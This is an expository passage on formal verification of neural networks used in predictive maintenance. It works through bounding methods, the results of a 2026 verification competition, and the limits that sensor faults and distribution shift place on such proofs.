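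With ordinary aviation software, engineers can notice a missing requirement by tracing each piece of code back to the requirement it serves and measuring how much of the code their tests run. Code that serves no requirement, or that no test reaches, suggests that something is missing. Cofer points out that neither method works for a neural network. Its weights do not correspond to individual design decisions, and a few tests can activate every part of it. Including overheating in the list of requirements therefore depends on an engineer knowing that a bearing can become very hot before it starts to vibrate.

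## Proving a requirement for every input in a set

The set of inputs that a requirement covers is usually infinite, so engineers cannot show that a network meets the requirement by testing every input. A verifier instead computes limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the set. For convolutional ReLU networks of the size used in predictive maintenance, this can take only seconds if the set is a small neighbourhood of one recorded window.

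### A proof for two inputs

Suppose a network estimates a pump's remaining life from two scaled readings, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

remaining days = 100 − 50h₁ − 80h₂

The set contains every input with x₁ and x₂ both between 0.5 and 0.7, and the network must output at least 65 days for each of these inputs.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each number separately. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The output is therefore at least

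100 − 50 × 0.2 − 80 × 0.4 = 58

Because 58 is below 65, this doesn't prove the requirement. It doesn't refute it either, because no input in the set gives 58 days. The value of h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, while h₂ reaches 0.4 only when both inputs are 0.7.

A better method keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. In this set x₁ + x₂ − 1 is never negative, so h₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. The other unit can be on or off, which leaves two cases:

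- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is 180 − 130x₁ − 30x₂.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, h₁ is 0 and the output is 180 − 80x₁ − 80x₂.

Both formulas give lower values as either input rises, so the output is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.7, where both give 68 days. The requirement therefore holds for every input in the set. A requirement of at least 70 days would be false, with this point as a counterexample.

### Star sets, bound propagation and branch-and-bound

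Real networks have thousands of units, so verifiers need a systematic way to do this. One is the star set, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as all points of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a centre, the vectors v are directions, and the coefficients α can take any values that satisfy the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q. In the example, the centre is (0.6, 0.6), the directions are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

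The weighted sums in a layer map one star exactly to another. The verifier applies the weights to the centre and the directions, adds the bias to the centre, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. In the example, x₁ − x₂ becomes 0.1α₁ − 0.1α₂. The ReLU that follows is harder, because this number can be positive or negative. An exact method cuts the star into the two cases above. One part gets the extra inequality α₁ ≥ α₂, and the other gets α₁ ≤ α₂ and h₁ = 0. Computing the set of possible outputs layer by layer is called reachability analysis.

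Every undecided unit, meaning one that could be on or off within the set, can double the number of stars. Twenty undecided units can produce about a million. An approximate method therefore keeps a single star and encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₁, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so h₁ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Replacing h₁ with this limit gives a lower bound on the output of 175 − 105x₁ − 55x₂, which is 63 days at its lowest. That is better than 58 but still short of 65.

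Bound propagation uses the same kind of straight-line limits without storing the whole set. It works backward from the output, replacing each layer with these limits until only the inputs remain. These calculations run fast on graphics processors. In the example, they also give 63.

In branch-and-bound, the verifier first uses a fast method to compute a limit for the whole problem. If the limit is not good enough, it splits the problem, computes a limit for each part, and keeps splitting only the parts that still fall short. It can split an undecided unit into "on" and "off", as in the example, or divide the set of inputs. With interval arithmetic alone, halving both input ranges gives four boxes with lower limits of 79, 76, 66 and 63 days. Only the 63-day box falls short, and splitting it into four raises the lowest limit to 65.5 days, so seven boxes are enough to prove the requirement.

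### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false requirement proved. Interval arithmetic is sound, since the output in the example really is at least 58. A program is unsound if it tries a thousand random inputs and reports a proof when it finds no violation. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 verification competition, uses a more refined version of this method, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

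A verifier is complete if it can prove every true requirement, given enough time. Interval arithmetic without splitting is incomplete, because it could not prove the 65-day requirement. For ReLU networks, a method that can split every undecided unit is both sound and complete, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

This difficulty is probably unavoidable in general, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly find a counterexample if it is given the right combination of "on" and "off" units, since the network is linear for that combination. It also means that deciding whether a counterexample exists is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every statement in a list true, where each statement has a form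 such as "a or b or not c".

Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks built from such puzzles in their report on the 2026 competition. One way to build such a network is to represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1. The expression

max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1)

is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero forces every variable to be false or true. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. In that case max(0, c − a − b) is 1, and for every other combination it is 0. An input that makes all these expressions zero therefore solves the puzzle. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success. Even very small networks can be hard in this sense. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites a paper titled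 *Reachability is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

However, NP-completeness describes only the worst case. Four tools in the competition settled all 100 puzzle networks, some with 100 variables, within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per network. Engineers have to try verifying a particular maintenance network to find out whether it is hard to verify.

### A battery and a jet engine

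An early attempt was the 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, who used approximate star sets in a tool called NNV. Besides the simulated turbofan engine, they checked a network that estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from its voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. Each window had 30 time steps. They added noise in four patterns and required every possible output to stay within 5% of the battery's actual charge. These are the results for 100 consecutive windows, with noise as a percentage of the mean:

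| Noise affects | Noisy numbers | Windows proved at 1% noise | Windows proved at 2.5% noise | Average time at 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, last time step | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| One channel, all time steps | 30 | 100% | 100% | 21 s |
| All channels, last time step | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 s |
| All channels, all time steps | 150 | 100% | 0% | 59 s |

The method was incomplete, so the drop from 100% to 0% does not necessarily mean that the network suddenly failed. The method computes a range that contains every possible output but may also contain values that the network cannot produce. At 2.5% noise on all channels, on average 74% of the computed range lay within the permitted one. The score of 0% means that the tool proved the requirement for none of the windows. Pal and colleagues report no counterexamples, so the score does not show that 2.5% noise would push the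 estimate out of the permitted range. An exact method might have proved the requirement for some of the 100 windows.

The turbofan result from the previous section, at most 13 of 100 windows proved, doesn't separate poor accuracy from poor robustness, because the permitted range was centred on the true remaining life. Centring it on the network's output for the noise-free window would have measured robustness alone, and accuracy can be measured without a verifier. It is also unclear how much noise the network had to tolerate, because the paper's text gives the levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its results table gives 1%, 2.5% and 5%.

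The check took about one second per window when a single reading was noisy, and 33 to 108 seconds when one sensor was noisy throughout the window. At 108 seconds each, 100 windows take three hours. Pal and colleagues did not test noise on all 17 sensor and settings channels at all 30 time steps, because 510 uncertain numbers would have required too much computation. They add that noise in industry is unlikely to affect every channel for a long period. That may be true of random noise, but a fault in a shared power supply or data logger could affect every channel for that long.

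They also checked whether the engine's estimated life falls over time, by fitting a straight line through the computed limits. This check does not guarantee a falling estimate, although they write that it does. For example, a line fitted through the estimates 50, 40, 45 and 30 slopes downward, even though the estimate rises from 40 to 45.

### Attacks, bounds and exact solving at Airbus

Pal and colleagues used the same method for every window. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, compared three methods on the same networks and then combined them. The networks estimate 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, in place of a slow engineering simulation. Airbus wants to use such estimates to adapt maintenance to each aircraft's history, instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet. The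 networks were research prototypes with two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units.

The requirement was that if every load changes by up to 5%, no stress estimate changes by more than 5%. For estimates between −10 and 10, the limit was a fixed change of 1. The researchers checked this requirement around each of 1,000 test points.

Airbus had previously sampled random inputs near each point, which is a poor way to find the worst case when there are many inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of 216 inputs, each with an error between −1 and 1. The largest possible error in the sum is 216, but random errors mostly cancel out. If they are spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation of the sum is only about 8.5, so random sampling would practically never get near 216. An adversarial attack repeatedly calculates which direction to move each input in to change the output most, then takes a small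 step that way. It would quickly find the worst input in this example.

The study compared such attacks with bound propagation and with an exact solver, which treats the state of each ReLU unit as a yes-or-no variable. These are the results for a network trained for two passes through the data:

| Method | Points refuted | Points proved | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 | 0 | 558 | 10.7 s |
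| Bound propagation | 0 | 554 | 446 | 3.3 s |
| Exact solver | 442 | 558 | 0 | 267 s |
| All three in sequence | 442 | 558 | 0 | 16.6 s |

In the sequence, each method received only the points that the earlier ones had left undecided, so the exact solver had to deal with just four. The attack had in fact found every point where the requirement fails. But nobody could have known this from the attack alone, because a failed attack may simply have missed the counterexample. (The paper's review of earlier work swaps the terms "complete" and "incomplete", but the description of its own method has them right.)

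A network trained for 500 passes was slightly less stable, with 448 points refuted. It was also harder to verify, as bound propagation left 23 points undecided and the sequence took 320 seconds. Longer training did not make the estimates more stable, and Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that stability has to be part of the training objective. A failure rate of 44% is high, but a point counts as failed if even one of its 81 estimates changes too much.

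### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

One of the benchmarks, from Collins Aerospace, contains three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component that deteriorates during flight. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and biases and use only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units. Each input window holds 400 to 800 numbers. The benchmark's 62 instances cover robustness, monotonicity and if-then requirements.

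Seven tools each settled all 62 requirements, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Most proofs took between 0.3 and 13 seconds, depending on the tool, and most counterexamples took less. An eighth tool, CORA, proved the same 45 but found no counterexamples. SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one requirement as proved. Checking premise 2 is no longer the obstacle for networks and requirements of this kind, though more than a quarter of the requirements turned out to be false.

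Results on other benchmarks show what makes verification hard:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights and biases | Instances | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life (Collins) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Image generation | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 20 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
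| Hard image classification | at least 3,072 | – | 60 | 38 |

The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. The best tool settled every instance for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. The number of undecided units depends on how large the input set is. Some of the VGG16 requirements let only a single pixel change, and the Collins robustness requirements let at most 16 numbers change. Pal and colleagues gave up on a case with 510 uncertain numbers.

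The 63% score on hard image networks measures how the tools do on deliberately difficult cases, not how often they fail on image networks in general. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed the benchmark, first ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to settle about 5% of them. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the competition, including 18 from that 5%.

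### Wrong answers and proofs that can be checked

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main part of the competition:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

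Agate's developer attributes its result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that the output meets the requirement. A false proof is much worse, because it could lead someone to put a faulty network into service. Ladner and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of error in these totals.

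False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns 10 points. Two benchmarks address this problem. One uses the puzzle networks, which have known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find.

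All seven successful tools agreed on the 45 proofs for the Collins networks. This is somewhat weaker evidence than seven independent confirmations, because one of the tools, n2v, is a rewrite of NNV by the same group.

A better solution is for the verifier to write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the example at the start of this section, the proof could consist of two identities:

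180 − 130x₁ − 30x₂ = 68 + 130(0.7 − x₁) + 30(0.7 − x₂)

180 − 80x₁ − 80x₂ = 68 + 80(0.7 − x₁) + 80(0.7 − x₂)

The terms in brackets are never negative in the stated set, so both outputs are at least 68. The checker only has to multiply out the brackets and confirm that the two cases cover the whole set. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the numbers. A proof with a million branches needs a million such identities, which makes the file large but no harder to understand.

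Ladner and colleagues call it a longer-term goal to require such proofs in the competition. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second, built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. It gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition. But if AI writes verifiers faster than people can review them, there is more reason to require proofs that can be checked by a small program people have read carefully.

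### What lies between recorded windows

Like the ForMuLA proofs, most of these are local, and a few units are enough to hide a large error between two verified neighbourhoods. Take a network with one input:

remaining days = 10 + 800 × [max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)]

Suppose the plant has two recorded windows from pumps with 10 days left, one at x = 0.2 and one at x = 0.8. A verifier proves that the network outputs exactly 10 days for every x within 0.15 of either value. Both proofs are correct, but the network outputs 90 days at x = 0.5, which neither proof covers. Changing the network's coefficient from 800 to 8,000 would raise this output to 810 days without affecting either proof.

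With one input, verifying the whole range from 0 to 1 would reveal the spike at once. This approach still works for a handful of inputs. In the competition, three tools settled all 12 instances of a benchmark for control systems with two to six inputs. Its requirements must hold throughout a bounded space of possible states. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and their requirements cover large parts of the input space.

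The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and cutting each range into ten gives 100,000, which a computer can check. But the turbofan network takes 510 numbers, and halving each range once gives 2⁵¹⁰ boxes, or about 3 × 10¹⁵³.

Branch-and-bound splits the input set only where its limits on the network's output are too loose to prove the requirement, so it doesn't have to check every small part separately. It can also split on whether a unit is on or off instead of splitting the inputs. This lets verifiers handle small neighbourhoods around a recorded window, even in hundreds of dimensions, because most units there are either always on or always off. Over the full range of every sensor, nearly all units are undecided, and the limits become so loose that almost every part needs another split.

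Engineers could make the problem smaller by condensing the window into, say, five condition indicators and giving only those to the network. A verifier could then plausibly cover the entire range of the indicators. But the proof would not cover the program that calculates the indicators, and the network could not detect a fault that leaves all five unchanged.

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only a finite number of points and do not establish robustness for a continuous range of inputs. For a maintenance network that takes hundreds of raw readings as input, premise 2 is therefore realistic only if the stated set is a collection of small neighbourhoods or if the network's design guarantees the requirement.

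### Recurrent networks and transformers

The Collins networks are convolutional and use only ReLU units, which suits verifiers well. Many remaining-life networks are recurrent or contain transformers, and verification tools are less advanced for these.

When a verifier approximates a unit of a recurrent network with straight-line limits, it overestimates the range of values the unit can produce. This overestimate enters the summary that the network carries forward, so it affects every later step. If each step widened the estimated range by 10%, the range would be about 17 times as wide after 30 steps and 2,000 times as wide after 80.

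Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce this effect by splitting a few influential units, starting with the earliest time steps. In their example, a classifier's score for the right answer is at least 0.18, but a wrong answer could score up to 0.21, so the proof fails. After they split one early unit, the right answer's minimum score exceeds the wrong answer's maximum in both branches, by 0.23 to 0.19 and by 0.27 to 0.17. Their method verified more inputs than bound propagation without splitting, but took more computing time.

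They tested it on simple recurrent networks that classify images and pen strokes, not on sensor data. The long short-term memory networks common in maintenance research are harder to verify because they multiply computed values by each other. A ReLU unit split at zero is exactly linear in each branch, but splitting the range of a product only tightens the bounds on its value, so a verifier may never settle a requirement that the network only just meets.

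Several 2026 tools accept such networks in principle. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support both recurrent networks and transformers, according to their developers. NNV3, the latest version of the tool that Pal and colleagues used, handles recurrent networks and sequences of varying length, but Tumlin and colleagues do not list transformers among the network types it supports. None of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a recurrent network, so its results are not evidence of how well the tools verify recurrent networks.

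Some evidence on transformers comes from a benchmark with two image classifiers, each with about 70,000 weights and biases. Its designers kept the classifiers shallow and replaced one type of layer to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 robustness requirements within 100 seconds each. The requirements covered changes of at most 1/255 in each colour value. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it gave wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers also warn that this benchmark may not reveal tools that report false proofs, because they removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples.

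Chronos-2, the pretrained model that El-Ghoussani and colleagues used for the Nokia devices, is far larger than these classifiers. For networks that exact methods cannot handle, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode based on conformal prediction. This mode works for any network design because it only needs to run the network on inputs sampled from the stated set. But like other guarantees based on samples, its guarantee allows exceptions, so it cannot establish premise 2 for every input in the set.

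## Whether field sensor data stay inside the verified set

A proof covers a window of field sensor readings only if that window belongs to the verified set. This set is usually a box around a recorded window, made up of every window whose readings all lie within, say, 1% of the recorded ones. Seventeen channels over 30 time steps give 510 readings, and a single reading outside its range puts the window outside the box.

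Random noise alone can push new readings outside the verified set. Suppose a pump returns to exactly the condition in which the plant recorded the window, and every reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Because the recorded readings contain such errors too, a new reading differs from the recorded one by more than 1% about 16% of the time. The chance that all 510 readings stay within 1% is 0.843⁵¹⁰, or about 10⁻³⁸. Widening the box to 2.5%, which is five standard deviations, raises the chance to 81%.

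In the Collins benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a robustness requirement allows at most 16 input numbers to change. The several hundred others presumably stay at their recorded values, so a window from a new flight would be in the verified set only if it repeated hundreds of readings exactly. Such requirements test verifiers well, but premise 3 is false for practically every field window.

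### What sensors do in service

Sensors also develop faults, many of which last much longer than one reading. The table shows whether a window stays inside a 1% box under each of seven common faults, assuming the readings would otherwise match the recorded ones.

| Fault | What the network receives | Inside a 1% box? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | One sensor's readings are all off by the same amount | Only if the error is below 1% |
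| Drift | One sensor's error grows slowly | At first |
| Stuck value | One sensor repeats its last reading | Yes, if the recorded readings are steady |
| Spike | One reading is far from its neighbours | No |
| Dropout | Software fills a gap in one sensor's readings | Not if it writes zeros; usually if it draws a straight line and the readings are steady |
| Lost packets | Software fills the same gap in every channel from one gateway | As for dropout, but all channels must pass |
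| Clock out of step | One sensor's readings appear under the wrong hour | Yes while the readings are steady, no when the load changes |

If a gauge drifts 0.1% a day, its readings leave a verified box that allows 1% error after ten days. With hourly readings, a 30-step window spans little more than a day, so the drift within any one window is about 0.12% and the signal looks normal. A 5% box would last 50 days, but a network required to tolerate 5% errors can also miss an early bearing fault that changes the readings by that much.

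A stuck sensor can hide a fault by keeping the window inside the box. Suppose a temperature sensor sticks at 60°C on a healthy pump, and the bearing later heats up to 90°C. Unless another sensor registers the heat, the window still matches a healthy recording, so the network outputs a long remaining life, as required for those readings. Premise 3 is true here, but premise 1 is false because a requirement about readings does not capture what maintenance needs when the readings no longer describe the pump.

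### Signals that no machine could produce

Engineers could make the set so large that field data rarely leave it, for example by letting every reading vary over its whole range in the training data. Suppose two temperature sensors sit on the same bearing. In the training data, each scaled reading varies from 0.1 to 0.9, but the two never differ by more than 0.1. The network computes

remaining days = 100 − 60 max(0, x₁ − x₂)

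and must output at least 60 days. A verifier that checks the full ranges finds a counterexample at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, where the output is 52 days. The proof fails because of a bearing that is hot and cold at the same time.

With 510 inputs (30 cycles of 17 channels), even a small box contains many signals that are very unlikely to occur in the field. In one of them, a temperature that rises with engine wear is 1% too high in every odd cycle and 1% too low in every even one. An engine would have to wear out and recover every other cycle to produce this signal. Sensor noise could produce it in principle, but the chance that 30 random errors have exactly this pattern of signs is about one in a billion, even for this one channel. A verifier still has to treat this window like any other in the box.

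Aviation engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work its operational design domain, or operating range. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Liu says this range is usually approximated by a box formed from each input's range in the training data. The box treats the inputs as independent, so it can include combinations outside the true operating range, and counterexamples found there are irrelevant to certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest set that contains every recorded point and the straight line between any two points in the set. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data.

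Every point in the hull is a weighted average of recorded points:

x = w₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + wₙx⁽ⁿ⁾, where every weight w is at least 0 and the weights add up to 1

In the example, the two sensors differ by at most 0.1 at every recorded point, and therefore at every weighted average of those points. The network therefore outputs at least 94 days throughout the hull, and the requirement holds. Because the constraints on the weights are linear, the hull is a star set with the recorded points as its directions. Liu notes that leading verifiers can handle such hulls directly and reports case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks.

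The hull can still include conditions that the machine never meets. If a pump runs at either 1,500 or 3,000 revolutions per minute, the hull also contains an average window at 2,250, where the pump might resonate. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured this effect by removing one region from aircraft collision-avoidance data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points from that region, while their own method, which surrounds every recorded point with a small region of influence, accepted 4.2%. The boundary their method produces is curved, so a verifier that needs linear constraints would have to approximate it. They tested the method on artificial data with up to 12 dimensions, far fewer than 510.

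The hull can also be too small when there are many inputs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) notes that the hull scales poorly to higher dimensions. In 510 dimensions, the hull of 510 or fewer windows is flat, like a triangle in a room, so a new window with independent noise in every reading will fall outside it. Engineers would have to add a margin for noise on every side.

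*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines require developers to show that their data cover the whole operating range. It describes a method for showing this, which groups related parameters, excludes physically impossible combinations, and divides the critical parts of the range more finely.

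The hull excludes the window in which one temperature sensor reads 0.9 and its neighbour reads 0.1. A fault in either sensor can produce that window, so the counterexample is irrelevant only while both sensors work.

### Two benchmarks of sensor faults

Two 2026 benchmarks measure how much sensor faults increase the errors of neural networks. Neither includes remaining-life prediction, but both use networks that take windows of sensor data as input.

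In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann and colleagues used four real data sets: air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic. Each model received 96 hours of readings and forecast the next 6 or 96. The researchers then corrupted the readings with one of eight faults at a time while leaving the correct answer unchanged:

- Four faults change the values: drift, reduced amplitude, noise and spikes.
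- Two stretch or compress part of the history in time.
- Two remove information: a stuck sensor and missing data.

Each fault had a severity drawn at random between zero and a maximum. For drift, the maximum was 0.75 standard deviations of the channel. For a bearing temperature with a mean of 60°C and a standard deviation of 4°C, that would be 3°C, or 5% of the mean, well outside a 1% box. Most faults affected up to half of the eligible channels at once.

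One study compared seven forecasters by dividing each one's mean squared error under its worst fault by its error on clean data. On the wind turbine data, a simple forecaster that repeats the last reading had a ratio of 1.32. Two networks were slightly more accurate than a recurrent network on clean turbine data, but the recurrent network had the lowest error under its worst fault. A plant that chose its network by accuracy on clean data would therefore have picked one with a higher error under its worst sensor fault.

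Methods meant to make networks robust helped only in some cases. One common technique, rescaling every window by its own mean and spread, lowered the average clean error on the traffic data by 0.063 but raised the fault ratio by 0.267. The pretrained model Chronos-2 had the largest fault ratio on the transformer and traffic data. It was tested on forecasting without further training, so this result is only weak evidence about using it to predict remaining life.

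In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that use other sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as a battery's charge or a tyre's temperature. They used nine data sets and ten faults: bias, noise, two kinds of scaling error, two kinds of drift, outliers, two kinds of saturation, and a sensor stuck at a constant value. They corrupted one channel at a time, at 20 levels of severity, and averaged the error over all combinations. The table gives this average divided by the error on clean data, so 1.00 would mean the faults did not increase the average error.

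| Model | Type | All nine data sets | Battery charge | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 1.28 | 2.16 | 1.01 |
| CatBoost | Decision trees | 1.39 | 3.67 | 1.01 |
| PatchTSMixer | Neural network | 1.40 | 2.61 | 1.01 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | Recurrent network | 1.53 | 5.55 | 1.01 |
| TST | Transformer | 1.72 | 3.76 | 1.01 |
| ModernTCN | Convolutional network | 2.11 | 9.20 | 1.06 |

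The convolutional network was the most accurate on clean data and the least robust. The figures for the chemical process may be low because it has 33 channels, and the average includes faults in channels that a model barely uses. Stuck sensors raised the error the most, by 92% on average across models and data sets, compared with 7% for the mildest kind of saturation.

Brandt and colleagues also recorded the lowest severity at which any fault made a model no better than always predicting the average of the training data. For several models this was 0.05, the lowest level tested. Even at that severity, a stuck sensor sends a constant instead of its signal, so the model loses that channel completely. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these models are extremely sensitive to tiny errors.

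Training the transformer on deliberately difficult inputs lowered its ratio from 1.72 to 1.25 but raised its error on clean data. Windmann and colleagues found that the same kind of training lowered the fault ratio on the air-quality and turbine data but raised it on the traffic data. Both benchmarks use artificial faults, and neither estimates how often each fault occurs in a factory. Windmann and colleagues state that their scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits".

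### New loads, replaced parts and unfamiliar failures

Even when every sensor works, field data can differ from the network's training and test data. This distribution shift can change the inputs, as when a plant runs a pump at a higher load or moves it outdoors. It can also change the correct output for the same inputs. If a new make of bearing vibrates like the old one but fails at half the crack depth, its windows may stay inside the verified set even though its remaining life is much shorter.

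Sensor inputs can shift without any fault, for example when a machine changes speed. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on the Case Western data, but on another data set accuracy collapsed when the shaft turned at a speed absent from training. The fixed window length may be part of the reason. A window of a tenth of a second covers one revolution at 600 revolutions per minute and 1.33 at 800, so the same defect produces a different pattern.

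For remaining life, *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) compares networks trained on one subset of NASA's simulated engines and tested on another. The error is the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors:

| Trained on | Tested on | What changes | Error in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | FD002 | Six operating conditions instead of one | 17.2 |
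| FD001 | FD003 | Fan faults as well as compressor faults | 51.5 |
| FD003 | FD001 | Compressor faults only | 60.8 |

The error was three times as large with an unfamiliar fault type as with unfamiliar operating conditions. The fan faults are unlikely to explain all of this, because a network trained on both fault types did even worse on engines with only one of them (last row). Some other difference between the two subsets must also affect the network.

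Adaptation methods use unlabelled sensor data from the new engines to align them with the old ones. In the first case, seven of the eight methods made the error worse. In the second case, the best method reduced the error from 51.5 to 19.4 cycles. According to the review, the unlabelled data available in practice come mostly from healthy engines, with little or nothing from the period before failure. If a certain failure has never occurred at a plant, the plant has no data windows leading up to it, labelled or not.

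Conformal prediction intervals also lose their coverage guarantee under such a shift, because the guarantee assumes exchangeability. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods with a 95% coverage target on seven engineering data sets, one of which used FD001 engines for training and FD003 engines for testing. On data like the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases in every data set. Under the strongest shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

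A network that diagnoses faults faces a similar problem, because it chooses from a fixed list. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines a harder task in which the network must also recognise when a fault is not on the list. Robustness proofs do not help with this, because a network can give an unlisted fault, such as a cracked shaft, the same wrong label, "misalignment", at every point in a verified box of inputs.

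### Deliberately falsified readings

Someone may also falsify sensor data. Statistical noise models assume that errors are independent of how the network processes them, so that they mostly cancel out and harmful combinations are rare. An attacker who chooses the errors can produce a harmful combination every day, even if noise would produce it only once in a million years. A proof for a box does not depend on that assumption, because it covers every error inside the box, whoever chose it. But an attacker can also choose errors outside the box, and the false readings can still look ordinary. Windmann and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their scores, so a good result in their benchmark is not evidence of protection against such attacks.

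### Proofs for named faults

The best reply to the problem of sensor faults is to prove requirements for the faults themselves instead of for a box. A bias adds the same error b to all 30 readings from one sensor. Brandt and colleagues define a linear drift across a window of T readings as

x̃ₜ = xₜ + b × t/(T − 1), for t = 0, …, T − 1

The only unknown in either case is b, so the verifier only has to check a line segment instead of a box with 510 dimensions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear along that segment, and the verifier can therefore handle much larger errors. One recorded window with 17 channels gives 561 such problems: 17 for bias, 17 for drift, 17 for a sensor stuck at an unknown constant, and 510 for a spike in any one reading. A clock that is wrong by a whole number of steps requires no proof, because engineers can shift the channel and run the network. Adding ordinary noise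 brings back the other dimensions, but the box around each segment can be much smaller than one meant to contain the faults.

The maintenance department can also use such a proof to decide how often to recalibrate the gauge. If the requirement holds for a bias of up to 5% and the gauge drifts by 0.1% a day, technicians have to recalibrate it at least every 50 days.

For some faults, there is no useful requirement to prove. If the network must give nearly the same estimate whatever constant value a temperature sensor is stuck at, it can hardly use steady readings from that sensor. A network that meets this requirement will miss overheating that only that sensor registers. The list of faults must also be complete, including combinations. With 17 channels, there are 136 pairs to check for simultaneous biases, and both benchmarks leave interactions between different faults for later work.

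### Checking inputs at run time

A system can also check whether each new window lies in the verified set before using the network's answer. If the set consists of boxes around recorded windows, the system compares the new window with each recorded one. FD001 has 17,731 training windows in the version used by the domain-adaptation review. At 510 readings per window, the check takes about 9 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. If the window lies in no box, the system reports that it has no verified answer, and the plant relies on its regular inspections.

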